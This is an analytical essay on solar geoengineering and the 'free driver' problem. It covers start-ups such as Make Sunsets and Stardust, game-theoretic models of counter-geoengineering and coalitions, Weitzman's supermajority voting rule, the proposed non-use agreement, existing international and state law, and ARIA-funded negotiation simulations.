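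Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, has been trying a version of this since 2022. It first launched balloons carrying sulfur dioxide in Mexico. After a second round in 2023, the Mexican government announced that it intended to ban the practice. The company then moved its launches to Nevada and California, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. When the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information in April 2025, Make Sunsets disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulfur dioxide. By Smith and Wagner's figures, that amount would cool the planet by roughly a hundred-millionth of a degree.

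Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" for each gram of sulfur dioxide it releases, and SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* counts more than 870 buyers. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, the company claims it could offset a year's new warming with $7 million of sulfur dioxide and $23 million of deployment costs. The campaign group complains that the company offers no scientific evidence, and the claim does look far too optimistic. Smith and Wagner's programme uses 200,000 tons to produce 0.02 °C of cooling, roughly a year's warming at the current rate. To do the same for $30 million, Make Sunsets would have to buy and lift each ton for $150, about a tenth of what Smith and Wagner expect with purpose-built aircraft.

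Luke Iseman, a co-founder of Make Sunsets, acknowledged to Michigan Public (2024) that the work is partly a performance. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, but in December Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reported that it had 13 months of cash left. An earlier Green Prophet article put one month's revenue at $9,414 and spending at $40,135. According to Chalmin's *geoengineering the stratosphere*, the company has also said that others may use its patented method without paying royalties. This could encourage imitators, but it would not reduce the cost of lifting each ton of sulfur dioxide.

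### What is Stardust trying to sell?

Stardust Solutions is a more serious venture, founded in 2023 by three Israeli physicists, two of whom had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round in October 2025. It is developing its own reflective particles to use instead of sulfur, along with equipment to disperse and monitor them. It wants to sell to governments and has hired lobbyists in Washington.

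A budget of $75 million is too small to cool the planet. By Smith's cost estimate, it would pay for about a day and a half of cooling by 1 °C, and it is about 3% of what Smith and Wagner's aircraft would cost to develop.

Stardust's intentions are less clear. The company describes its work as research and development, not deployment, and its own researchers called deployment premature in May 2026. But *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter, reported that the company planned controlled airborne experiments in April 2026 and aimed for deployment by the end of the decade. These accounts are consistent only if governments come to support deployment within a few years.

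Its chief executive has pledged not to deploy without approval from governments, according to Just Security. If kept, that promise would prevent the company from acting entirely on its own, but it might not prevent free driving, because one government's approval could be enough.

Public opposition has stopped more cautious projects. Harvard planned the SCoPEx experiment to study how tiny quantities of particles behave in the stratosphere, but abandoned it in 2024 after years of controversy over governance and consent. Make Sunsets carried on despite similar objections. A university with a reputation to protect may be easier to restrain than a start-up that benefits from publicity.

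Interest in the field is growing quickly. Chalmin reports that funding for research on reflecting sunlight nearly tripled in 2025. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard warns that states and companies increasingly seem to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage.

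None of this has made a lone company or individual a plausible free driver. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Companies could still matter as suppliers. If Stardust succeeded, a government could buy particles and dispersal equipment instead of spending years developing them. More countries might then be able to start geoengineering, although they would also need aircraft, and solid particles involve more scientific uncertainty than sulfur.

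## What happens when other countries can respond?

In Weitzman's model, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone because the others cannot undo what it does. Real governments could impose sanctions or apply other pressure, cancel the cooling with their own technology, form a coalition to control it, or cut emissions so that the free driver had less warming to offset.

### Two ways to cancel the cooling

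Counter-geoengineering means using technology to cancel the effect of someone else's solar geoengineering. Nobody can do it yet. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) divides the possible methods into two kinds.

Countervailing methods would warm the planet, most obviously by adding greenhouse gases, but many of the strongest gases last far too long. Sulfur hexafluoride stays in the air for more than 3,000 years, so it would keep warming the planet long after the cooling programme had ended. Difluoromethane, which lasts about five years, would be more suitable. Countries could also release tiny particles with a metal coating less than 10 nanometres thick, which would let sunlight in but keep heat from escaping.

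Neutralizing methods would disable or remove the reflective particles. Aircraft might spray an alkaline substance to react with the sulfuric acid droplets, although this would work only if the resulting salt reflected less sunlight or fell out of the air sooner. They might also spread a material that makes the droplets clump together and fall. They could follow the free driver's planes and treat each plume before it dispersed.

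Parker and colleagues think neutralizing would be the better strategy. It would reverse what the free driver had done without adding a new source of warming, which would leave less room for miscalculation, and it might seem less hostile. They do not count shooting down the aircraft as counter-geoengineering, because that would be a military attack.

### When a threat becomes a veto

Parker and colleagues illustrate the strategy with a simple game. Country A decides whether to cool the planet, and country B then decides whether to counter it. A would like to cool the planet if B did nothing. B would rather counter the cooling than accept it. But both would prefer no intervention to cooling and countering together. If A knows this, it can see that cooling would lead to the result it likes least, so it holds back, and B prevents the cooling without releasing anything.

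In effect, B has a veto, which could greatly reduce the total loss. In the first five-nation example, a veto held by nation A, which wants no cooling, would reduce the loss from 4.875 to 0.875.

The veto works only if the free driver believes the threat. Parker and colleagues set three conditions:

- Countering must be cheap compared with the damage that the threatening country expects from the cooling. It can still cost much more than the cooling itself.
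- The side effects on health and the environment must be tolerable.
- The substance must not last much longer in the air than the particles it counters.

It is unclear whether any known substance meets all three requirements. Even difluoromethane would outlast sulfur droplets by a few years. Parker and colleagues also expect that only fairly powerful countries could counter geoengineering, so those with the most to lose might not have a veto.

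A veto can also do harm. One country could block cooling that nearly every other country wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. In reality, neither side would know for sure how determined the other was, so each might keep escalating in the hope that the other would back down. This contest would unfold more slowly than a nuclear crisis, because it takes months or years of flights to measurably affect the climate. That would leave time to negotiate.

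### Clash or cooperation?

Heyen and colleagues examined what happens if neither country moves first. Suppose one country wants 2.0 °C of cooling and its neighbour wants none. As before, losses from the wrong temperature weigh four times as much as costs, so each country's loss is

$$L_i=2\,(x_i-y)^2+\tfrac12\,g_i^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the cooling it wants, $y$ is the cooling the world gets, and $g_i$ is the country's own contribution, which is negative if it warms the planet.

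Without counter-geoengineering, the first country cools the planet by 1.6 °C and the neighbour has to accept it. With counter-geoengineering, the neighbour always counters at least a little, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. The first country then cools more to make up for it, the neighbour warms more in reply, and so on. They stop only because each extra step costs more than the last. By then the first country is cooling by 4.44 °C and the neighbour is warming by 3.56 °C, so the planet is just 0.89 °C cooler.

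Heyen and colleagues call this a "climate clash". They compare it with two possible treaties. Under a deployment treaty, the countries choose the level that is best for both together and share the work. Under a moratorium, neither intervenes at all. The losses in this example, rounded, are:

| Outcome | Cooling | Loss to the country that wants 2.0 °C | Loss to the country that wants none | Total |
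|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 1.60 °C | 1.60 | 5.12 | 6.72 |
| Climate clash | 0.89 °C | 12.35 | 7.90 | 20.25 |
| Deployment treaty | 0.94 °C | 2.35 | 1.88 | 4.24 |
| Moratorium | 0 °C | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |

A free driver that nobody can counter would refuse both treaties, because it does best on its own. Once it faces a clash, it would accept either. But its neighbour would now prefer the moratorium, which is worse for the two countries combined than free driving. The threat of a clash can therefore stop the free driver and still do more harm than good.

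Heyen and colleagues also estimated realistic values for the model, using data on how temperature affects economic growth and on the cost of spreading sulfur. On average, their two countries want 2.1 °C of cooling. They left open how far apart the countries' wishes are, because this was the hardest quantity to estimate. Their formulas give these results:

| Difference in preferred temperature | Without counter-geoengineering | With counter-geoengineering | Effect on both countries combined |
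|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.8 °C | Both cool, but too little | The same | None |
| 0.8–1.9 °C | Free driving | Climate clash | Worse |
| 1.9–2.0 °C | Free driving | Deployment treaty | Better |
| 2.0–3.6 °C | Deployment treaty | Deployment treaty | None |
| 3.6–4.0 °C | Deployment treaty | Moratorium | Worse |
| 4.0–5.8 °C | Free driving | Moratorium | Worse |
| Over 5.8 °C | Free driving | Moratorium | Better |

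The table suggests that counter-geoengineering is unlikely to solve the free-driver problem. Apart from one very narrow range, it helps only when the countries want extremely different temperatures. At a difference of 5.8 °C, one country wants 5 °C of cooling and the other wants 0.8 °C of warming.

However, these results depend heavily on which treaty the countries are assumed to choose. In the last three rows, both countries would accept either treaty rather than clash, but they disagree about which is better. Heyen and colleagues assume that they choose the moratorium, since doing nothing is the status quo. If they chose the deployment treaty instead, counter-geoengineering would do no harm at 3.6–4.0 °C and would be an improvement at every larger difference.

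The result also depends on the cost estimate, which looks low. It implies that 1 °C of cooling costs about $4 billion a year, less than a quarter of Smith's later figure. With Smith's figure, clashes would occur at differences of 2.1–6.8 °C instead of 0.8–1.9 °C. Higher costs make a clash less destructive, so countries have less reason to compromise to avoid one.

A deployment treaty is most likely if countering costs about five times as much as cooling, and a moratorium is most likely if it costs about a fifth as much. Clashes become more common if countering is either extremely cheap or extremely expensive. Heyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven countries, one of which wanted much more cooling than the other six. The free driver still disliked a treaty that included everyone, because the other six could outweigh it, but the threat of a clash made it much more willing to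 join a smaller group.

### Would countries keep to an agreement?

An agreement also has to hold when countries are tempted to break it. Lehmann models this with two groups of countries, one that wants a cooler planet and one that wants a warmer one. They play the same game repeatedly, and if either group breaks the agreement, both return to acting alone permanently. Each group loses when the temperature is not what it wants. It also loses from any geoengineering that either group does, because more of it could cause unforeseen ecological damage. The size of this second loss depends on $z$, which measures how risky people believe geoengineering to be.

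Suppose $z$ is 1, and one side wants 2 °C of cooling while the other wants 1 °C of warming. If each acts alone, the first cools the planet by 1.67 °C and the second warms it by 1.33 °C, for a net cooling of 0.33 °C. Together, they could get the same result with a ninth of the effort.

Lehmann found that agreements become less stable as the perceived risk rises. Fear makes countries more cautious, including about retaliating. If cheating would lead only to a mild contest, countries have less reason to be honest.

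The effect is real but small. A country will keep to the most stable agreement if it gives the next period at least a certain weight compared with the present one. From Lehmann's equations, that weight works out as

$$\delta_{\min}=\frac{z}{3z+2}.$$

The required discount factor is 0.2 when $z$ is 1 and 0.31 when $z$ is 10, and it can never exceed one third. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year would meet even the highest requirement if retaliation came within about 22 years. Other countries would probably notice a large fleet much sooner, so perceived risk alone is unlikely to ruin an agreement. Lehmann accepts that the model leaves out unequal power and undetected cheating. These seem more dangerous than perceived risk.

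In Lehmann's model, the stability of the best agreement does not depend on how much the two sides disagree about temperature, whereas for Heyen and colleagues the size of the disagreement matters greatly. The results differ because the models allow different agreements. Lehmann lets countries settle on any temperature, and the most stable choice is the one they would have reached by fighting, without the waste. A country with extreme wishes therefore already gets part of what it wants. Heyen and colleagues offer only two treaties, and neither gives extra weight to the country that could do the most damage by refusing. If diplomats can bargain over the temperature, strong disagreement may be less of an obstacle than the table above suggests.

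### Stopping a programme gets more dangerous with time

The same countries might be much less willing to stop a programme in its fortieth year than in its first. In their November 2026 paper, Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that a programme is hiding "ecological debt". In their main scenario, geoengineering keeps global warming at 2 °C while carbon dioxide continues to build up. The programme would be hiding about 0.5 °C of warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and about 1.5 °C at 800.

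They assume that the damage from a permanent stop grows faster than the debt. The productivity loss is 12.5% at 800 parts per million but less than 5% at 600. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but the general pattern is plausible because a larger debt means a larger jump in temperature.

Hartzmark and Shue list war, sanctions and political backlash among the things that could end a programme. Forcing a programme to stop in its first few years would do little damage, but after decades of rising emissions it could be a disaster for the free driver's opponents as well. Neutralizing the particles would be no safer than grounding the planes, since either would release the warming the programme had masked. So a threat to stop the free driver is most believable before the programme starts, and a country that gets through the early years could become very difficult to stop.

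### Coalitions that leave others out

Governments might prefer to control the cooling jointly. *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2013 study of this by Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira. In the 2013 model, a coalition chooses the level of cooling that is best for its members and can refuse to let other countries join.

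The first five-nation example shows why a coalition might refuse to admit another country. Suppose B, C and D form a coalition. With squared losses and no costs, they choose their average preference of 0.5 °C. Admitting E, which wants 2.0 °C, would raise the average to 0.875 °C. B and C together would lose more than D would gain, so the coalition does better without E.

Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira found that large coalitions can last. But McEvoy and colleagues point out that the model avoids the free-driver problem by assuming that outsiders cannot deploy. If E had its own aircraft, it could ignore the coalition and add the other 1.5 °C itself. An exclusive coalition therefore needs some way to stop outsiders from deploying, which in practice might mean including the United States or China.

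The threat of a free driver could also lead other countries to form a coalition. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that these countries might start cooling the planet jointly before a desperate country did so alone. But they could not freely choose how much to cool it, because the desperate country could add more cooling if they did too little.

Parker and colleagues doubt that a small coalition would seem any more legitimate than a single country, and a coalition would be harder to pressure. More realistic models may show which coalitions could hold together. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues develop a method for comparing more than 1,800 coalitions, taking account of regional differences in climate and economy.

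### Cutting emissions to restrain the free driver

Countries that fear too much cooling could also restrain the free driver by cutting their own emissions. McEvoy and colleagues call this reason to cut emissions the "anti-driver incentive."

In their model, countries first decide how much to cut and then how much to cool. The cuts by country $i$ are

$$q_i=\frac{b}{cn}-\frac{v\gamma_i}{c}+\frac{\varphi\,(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_i)}{c}.$$

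The first term is what the country would cut if geoengineering did not exist. It depends on the world's benefit from each unit of cuts ($b$), the number of countries ($n$), and how quickly costs rise ($c$). The second term reduces the cuts, because cooling partly substitutes for them. In this term, $\gamma_i$ is how strongly the country wants cooling when the world fails to cut enough, and $v$ is the value of each unit of cooling up to the level it wants. The third term is the anti-driver incentive. It grows with the harm from each unit of excess cooling ($\varphi$) and with the gap between this country's desire for cooling and the free driver's ($\gamma_{\max}$).

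Which effect is stronger depends on the country. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, as Weitzman assumed, countries that want less than three quarters of the free driver's level will cut emissions more than they otherwise would, while those that want more than that, including the free driver, will cut them less.

McEvoy and colleagues applied the model to the five regional groups of the United Nations, using an index of vulnerability to climate change to estimate how much cooling each would want. The African group was the most vulnerable and so became the free driver. Compared with a world without geoengineering, their formula implies that total cuts would:

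- fall by 18% if too much cooling is as bad as too little;
- fall by 1% if it is three times as bad;
- rise by 48% if it is nine times as bad.

Even in the last case, the world would make less than a third of the cuts that would be best without geoengineering. Agreements to cut more did not help much. None among more than two regions was stable, and the best closed only 19–25% of the gap between acting separately and the best possible result.

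In one example, the fear of a free driver was enough to make countries cut emissions until none of them wanted any cooling. But in that example excess cooling was almost 15 times as harmful as a shortfall, and four of the five countries wanted only an eighth as much cooling as the fifth, values that McEvoy and colleagues consider extreme.

They also suggest that geoengineering could give vulnerable countries more influence in climate talks, since richer countries would have a reason to cut emissions to keep them from using it. This may be too optimistic. Horton and colleagues think ten countries could build a suitable fleet of aircraft, and none of them is in Africa. A threat to deploy is not very credible from a country without aircraft, unless a more powerful country is willing to supply them.

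Hartzmark and Shue reach a different conclusion about emissions. In their main scenario, the prospect of geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax today by about 3.4% and makes fossil fuel companies 6.5% more valuable. Their model has a single planner who sets the tax for the whole world and no countries that dislike the cooling, so it has no anti-driver incentive. Later, once the ecological debt is large, each extra ton of carbon makes a sudden stop to geoengineering more damaging, and the best tax can be higher than it would be without geoengineering.

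The anti-driver idea has some experimental support. McEvoy and colleagues report that in a laboratory game run by Cherry and others in 2022, the threat of geoengineering led players to cut emissions more on average.

### What can laboratory games show about states?

Abatayo and colleagues also used their laboratory game to test counter-geoengineering. The student teams produced far too much geoengineering without it. Letting them counteract each other's production made the outcome worse, causing heavy overall losses and very unequal earnings. The damage was greater in large groups than between two sides.

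The payoffs help explain why. If removing a unit costs 4 tokens, as adding one did, a team that thinks the total is too high gains 6 by removing one, because it avoids a 10-token penalty. A team that thinks the total is now too low gains 6 by putting it back. The teams can continue until they reach a limit on what they can produce. Abatayo and colleagues found that these incentives explained only part of the losses, and that the players' behaviour made the losses larger.

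Side payments did little to help in the version of the game that Ghidoni and colleagues ran. McEvoy and colleagues point out that if the other countries pay the free driver to hold back, the country with the next-highest preference becomes the new free driver. In the first five-nation example, limiting the cooling to 0.2 °C would require paying E 0.45, D 0.15 and C 0.075. A and B would gain 2.7 between them, so they could afford the payments, but they would have to negotiate three deals instead of one, and each would succeed only if the others did.

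In the University of Bologna's *Solar geoengineering to cool the earth*, Marco Casari, one of the researchers behind both experiments, compares such work to testing a prototype aircraft in a wind tunnel. The comparison works well for testing rules and agreements. The students knew what they stood to gain or lose, and in the game with payments, software enforced every deal. Governments would have neither advantage. If side payments fail under such easy conditions, they would probably struggle in real diplomacy. Success in the laboratory would be less informative, because it might depend on those conditions.

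The games are a weaker guide to whether states would clash. A government that escalates could lose harvests or start a war, whereas a student loses only some tokens, so a government might be more careful. It would also have months or years to negotiate while the flights built up. But governments also worry about looking weak, and they answer to voters who may blame a foreign country for a drought. Small stakes and anonymous partners remove most of these pressures, so the experiments cannot show whether governments would escalate more or less readily than students.

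## What rules have been proposed to restrain a free driver?

Governments could also agree in advance on who may cool the planet and by how much. Economists, lawyers and campaigners have suggested rules ranging from a world assembly that votes on the temperature to a ban on developing the technology. The difficulty with all of these proposals is that the country that most needs restraining has the most to gain by refusing.

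### A vote that settles on the best level

Weitzman proposed a voting rule under which an increase in cooling would need a share $\lambda$ of the votes, while a decrease would need only $1-\lambda$. In his model, $\lambda$ measures how much worse too much cooling is than too little. If $\lambda$ were 3/4, it would take 75% of the votes to raise the level and 25% to lower it. Weitzman proved that a level of cooling survives every vote to change it under this rule if, and only if, it minimizes the world's total loss.

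The proof comes down to counting who wants more and who wants less. As before, $F(y)$ is the share of people who want $y$ or less. Let $F^-(y)$ be the share who want strictly less than $y$. The best level, $y^*$, satisfies

$$F^-(y^*)\le 1-\lambda\le F(y^*).$$

The right-hand inequality means that at most a share $\lambda$ of people want an increase, and the left-hand one that at most $1-\lambda$ want a decrease, so both motions fail, except in exact ties. A large increase fails too, because anyone who votes for it must want at least some increase. At any other level, one of the two groups is big enough to win, so the level changes.

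The rule works because it requires a majority just large enough for the gains to cover the losses. With $\lambda$ at 3/4, supporters of an increase must outnumber opponents by at least three to one, which is a three-quarters majority.

In the first five-nation example, each nation has 20% of the votes and the best level of cooling is 0.2 °C. C, D and E would vote to raise it to 0.5 °C, but their 60% falls short of the 75% needed. Only A would vote to lower it to zero, and its 20% falls short of the 25% needed. If there were no cooling, four of the five nations would vote to raise it to 0.2 °C. If E had already pushed it to 2.0 °C, any two of the other nations would have enough votes to lower it.

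A simple majority would do worse. It would set cooling at 0.5 °C, for a total loss of 1.05, compared with 0.875 for no cooling. If every nation had to agree to an increase, A would block all cooling. Any requirement between 60% and 80% keeps the level at 0.2 °C in this example. Weitzman thought a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a less cautious one two thirds.

Voting also gives nations no reason to exaggerate how much cooling they want. If the assembly averaged their stated wishes, E could get its 2.0 °C by claiming to want 8.5 °C. Under Weitzman's rule, E has one vote for more cooling, whatever amount it claims to want.

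But votes also don't reflect real differences in need. Even if each degree of cooling it lacked hurt E ten times as much, the nations would vote as before and stay at 0.2 °C. The theorem relies on the model's assumption that everyone has the same $\lambda$, which undercounts the harm to the people whom warming hurts most.

### Who would obey the assembly?

Weitzman sketched an institution to apply the rule. A permanent assembly would give each country votes in proportion to its population. Any increase in geoengineering would need three quarters of the votes, and a quarter would be enough for a decrease. An executive arm would carry out the decisions and penalize countries that ignored them, and a judicial arm would settle disputes. Ideally, countries would fix the threshold at a founding convention, before they knew which of them would want more cooling and which would want less.

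Weitzman wrote that his proposal was "almost surely" naive. Countries have very rarely let an international vote bind them. He had no good answer to why a country would give up its freedom to act, except to ask what the alternative was. But he thought the rule might be slightly easier to agree on than emission cuts, because countries would not have to argue first about who pays for what.

That advantage gives the free driver little reason to join. In the five-nation example, E has a loss of zero when it acts alone and 0.45 under the assembly. No threshold makes joining attractive, so E would join only if it expected something worse from staying out, such as sanctions or a costly contest with countries able to counter its cooling.

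The assembly would also give countries votes out of proportion to their power. India and China each have between 17% and 18% of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a decrease. The United States would have about 4% of the votes on a programme that it could run by itself. The executive arm would be responsible for penalizing a defiant country, but it would have no force of its own. A penalty on the United States or China would work only if other powerful countries were willing to impose it despite the harm to themselves.

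Letting a quarter of the votes lower the level of geoengineering also risks a sudden stop. Weitzman's model does not include time, so it sets no limit on how fast the assembly could turn off a programme that had been masking decades of warming. Sensible voters would take this danger into account, but the rule would not require them to.

### A promise never to use it

Supporters of a non-use agreement think no such assembly could work. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement grew out of an article that Frank Biermann and colleagues published in January 2022. Its central claim is that the current system of international institutions cannot govern planetary cooling fairly or effectively. Instead of choosing a level, governments would stop the technology from becoming available. They would:

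- stop their funding agencies from supporting its development;
- ban outdoor experiments;
- refuse to grant patents on it;
- promise not to deploy it, even if someone else had developed it;
- oppose it as a policy option in international institutions.

The idea has won considerable political support. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (Hassan, 2025) reports that African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023. They repeated the call in 2025 and urged African states to work towards a resolution at the UN General Assembly. In December 2023, the European Parliament asked the European Commission and member states to initiate an agreement. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu has made a similar call, citing the danger of one country acting alone.

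The African position does not fit some of the economic models. McEvoy and colleagues treated Africa as the free driver because it is the region most vulnerable to climate change, but its environment ministers want nobody to use the technology. Vulnerable countries may fear the side effects or dependence on a programme that somebody else controls, and an index of climate damage measures neither concern.

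Hassan, who works for a group that takes no position for or against solar geoengineering, objects mainly to how the 2022 proposal came about. Institutions in rich northern countries developed most of it, and campaigners sometimes present it as a global consensus that does not exist. Civil society was also largely absent from the African ministers' process. Hassan worries that a flat ban negotiated this way could close off scientific inquiry and sideline the communities it is meant to protect. This is an argument for a better process, which might still produce much the same agreement.

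Another criticism is that if the ban fails, a government might go ahead with little knowledge of the side effects and no agreed procedure for anyone to object. Legal Planet's *What if someone just does it?* (2021) describes a scenario in which opponents block research and governance, and a desperate government later acts alone, perhaps in a panic over mounting damage. The campaign would reply that without research there would be nothing ready to use. This reply is stronger for Stardust's engineered particles than for sulfuric acid, because sulfur is cheap and is already known from volcanic eruptions to cool the planet.

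As the five-nation examples showed, a complete ban does little harm when countries disagree strongly about cooling, but a lot of harm when they all want a lot of cooling.

Each government's own ministries, funding agencies and patent office would enforce the agreement. That could work well against companies, since investors have less reason to back a start-up without patents. But a government that wants to cool the planet does not need a patent, and no outside body would police it. Nation A's signature changes little, since A would never have deployed anyway. E's signature matters more, as do those of the roughly ten countries whose aerospace companies could build the fleet. If those ten refused to supply aircraft, a free driver without its own aerospace industry could not get the planes it needed. But if one of the ten was the free driver, the agreement would depend on that country keeping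 its word.

### What existing law covers

No treaty specifically regulates stratospheric aerosol injection, although several touch on it. The closest thing to a global rule dates from 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to ensure that no outdoor geoengineering took place until there was an adequate scientific basis, a proper assessment of the risks and effective governance. They made an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. As Hassan notes, the decision is not binding. The United States, one of the two countries best able to defy a rule on geoengineering, has also never ratified the convention and so had no part in adopting the decision.

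The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, is stricter but narrower. Its parties adopted an amendment in 2013 that would let them regulate marine geoengineering, starting with fertilizing the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon. Two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and only a handful did so in the following decade. Even if it took effect, it would cover only material placed in the sea, not sulfur dioxide released from an aircraft 20 km up.

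A 1977 convention bans military or other hostile use of techniques that modify the environment. A government cooling the planet to protect its own harvests could plausibly say it meant no harm. A country that released warming gases to punish that government might be closer to breaking the convention.

Lazard records that the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member, has considered two resolutions specifically on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. Switzerland proposed the first in 2019, and the United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. In 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to examine the subject. Several African and other developing countries feared that such a group would make the technology seem legitimate, and wanted the text to support not using it. Switzerland withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree.

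Neither resolution would have restrained anyone directly, but their failure shows how much depends on what happens when a vote fails. In Weitzman's assembly, a failed motion leaves the level of cooling where it was, so objections can block an increase. The Environment Assembly normally decides by consensus, so objections there can block a proposed restriction, which leaves no rule to stop a free driver from carrying on.

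Police and courts can enforce national and local bans. Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect the weather, temperature or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face a $100,000 fine and up to five years in prison. Some of the support for these laws came from believers in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are secret chemical sprays. The laws could still stop a company like Make Sunsets, though it could move its balloons to another state, just as it left Mexico after that country announced a ban. They cannot keep out particles released elsewhere, and a state cannot forbid a federal programme.

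Governments harmed by another country's programme would have little recourse. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and all five are among the ten countries that could probably build a suitable fleet. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Even if a court could hear the case, a country harmed by drought might wait decades for evidence that the cooling caused the drought.

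### Does precaution already require a ban?

Some lawyers think the law forbids more than these gaps suggest. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes an article by an international group of legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. Precaution is the principle that an activity that might cause serious harm should wait until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. The group cites recent advisory opinions in which international courts treat precaution as part of the care every state owes to others.

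The group also argues that only full-scale use would show what solar geoengineering does to the monsoon or to ecosystems. A programme large enough to produce that evidence would therefore impose the risks it was meant to assess. The group concludes that states must not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it, although ordinary climate research could continue.

This argument is strong against treating early deployment as an experiment but weaker against small outdoor tests. Releasing a few kilograms of particles to study how they behave could not reveal the effect on rainfall, but it would also pose almost no risk to rainfall. A ban on such tests has to rest on the fear that they will lead to deployment, which is a political judgment about what governments would do with the results.

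Precaution can also favor geoengineering if warming itself threatens disaster. Wewerinke-Singh responds that the cooling would only hide the warming, make it easier to continue emitting and bind future generations to maintain the cooling. In Weitzman's terms, the group's position amounts to setting $\lambda$ very close to 1. The best level of geoengineering is then the level the least enthusiastic people want, which is zero if some of them want none.

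Other bodies have drawn different conclusions from the same uncertainty. In a working paper in May 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but called continued research under global oversight prudent. The Amsterdam group criticizes UNEP for assuming that more research can solve problems that are not really gaps in knowledge, and that a role in research oversight can substitute for the power to decide. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers took a middle position in December 2024, recommending an EU-wide moratorium on deployment while leaving room for carefully governed research. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, reviewed the evidence for them.

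The Amsterdam finding is a scholarly argument, and no court has ruled on the question. Aarti Gupta, who contributed to the finding, also helped write the 2022 proposal for non-use. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but national judges can draw on them. In 2015, a Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster. Judges might similarly stop a free driver that had to obey its own courts, but they would offer much less protection against one whose courts answered to the ruling party.

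### The case for talks between the United States and China

Horton and colleagues start by asking who has enough power to enforce anything. They think only the United States and China could push through a large programme against strong opposition, so they want policymakers to get those two countries talking. They recommend scientific collaboration and "track II" diplomacy, in which academics and former officials meet unofficially and can explore ideas without committing their governments. The two governments may find common ground more easily before either has invested in aircraft and has a programme to defend.

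Horton and colleagues examined three Cold War disputes over places that eventually came under treaties, and each treaty offers a different model for governing geoengineering.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 went furthest. It set aside territorial claims, banned military activity and let its main members inspect each other's stations at any time. A similar deal on geoengineering could open airbases and factories to inspection. But countries had little to lose by waiting in Antarctica, whereas a country with failing harvests would have much to lose by delaying geoengineering.

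The test ban of 1963 involved no inspectors. Each side could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere with its own instruments, and each could probably detect a large solar geoengineering fleet too. The treaty still allowed underground testing, so the superpowers could give up atmospheric tests and still develop new weapons. A ban on solar geoengineering would leave no similar alternative, so a country that agreed to it would have to live with the heat.

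The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which followed international protests over the copper needles of Project West Ford, set a looser rule for space. It requires countries to consult others before an activity that might cause harmful interference, but it gives the others no veto. A duty to consult would at least prevent surprises, and two rivals might accept such a rule early on.

If both superpowers backed a rule, they could enforce it against the other eight capable countries, but each would have only its own strength to hold the other to it. The amount of cooling would also reflect what those two wanted. If B and D were the superpowers in the five-nation example, they might agree on a level between 0.2 and 0.8 °C, and the total loss would be between 0.825 and 1.575. If they were D and E, the level could be between 0.8 and 2.0 °C, and the loss could reach the full 4.875.

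The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, far below the three quarters that Weitzman would require to approve an increase in geoengineering. Horton and colleagues recognize the problem and urge decision-makers to ensure that other countries, especially poorer ones, are meaningfully represented, but they do not explain what would make the two superpowers listen to those countries.

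### What happened when people tried to negotiate

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has funded attempts to find out where such talks break down. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds. The 35 participants were academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners from several countries. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in a world with political tensions like today's.

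None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Worries about sovereignty and strategic advantage drove the talks more than worries about the climate. Players representing states also exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. This affects almost every rule in this section, because a government could easily evade a ban on deployment by calling its first eight aircraft an experiment, and a ban on outdoor experiments would require governments to give up the experiments the players were protecting.

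Participants often overlooked the scientists in the room, especially early on, and misinformation spread unchecked. Countries unable to produce or verify evidence themselves could not negotiate on equal terms. In an assembly like Weitzman's, such a country would have its full share of votes but might not know how to vote.

These results are better evidence about what obstructs an agreement than about whether one is possible. There were only three groups, and a different mix of people might have reached a deal. The organizers also chose difficult scenarios on purpose. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract apparently about the same simulations, describes workshops designed to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". Möller and Young explain in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that they chose this focus because international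 politics has become more aggressive. The participants also had only two days, whereas the Antarctic Treaty took more than a year of preparatory meetings, even with both superpowers already in favour.

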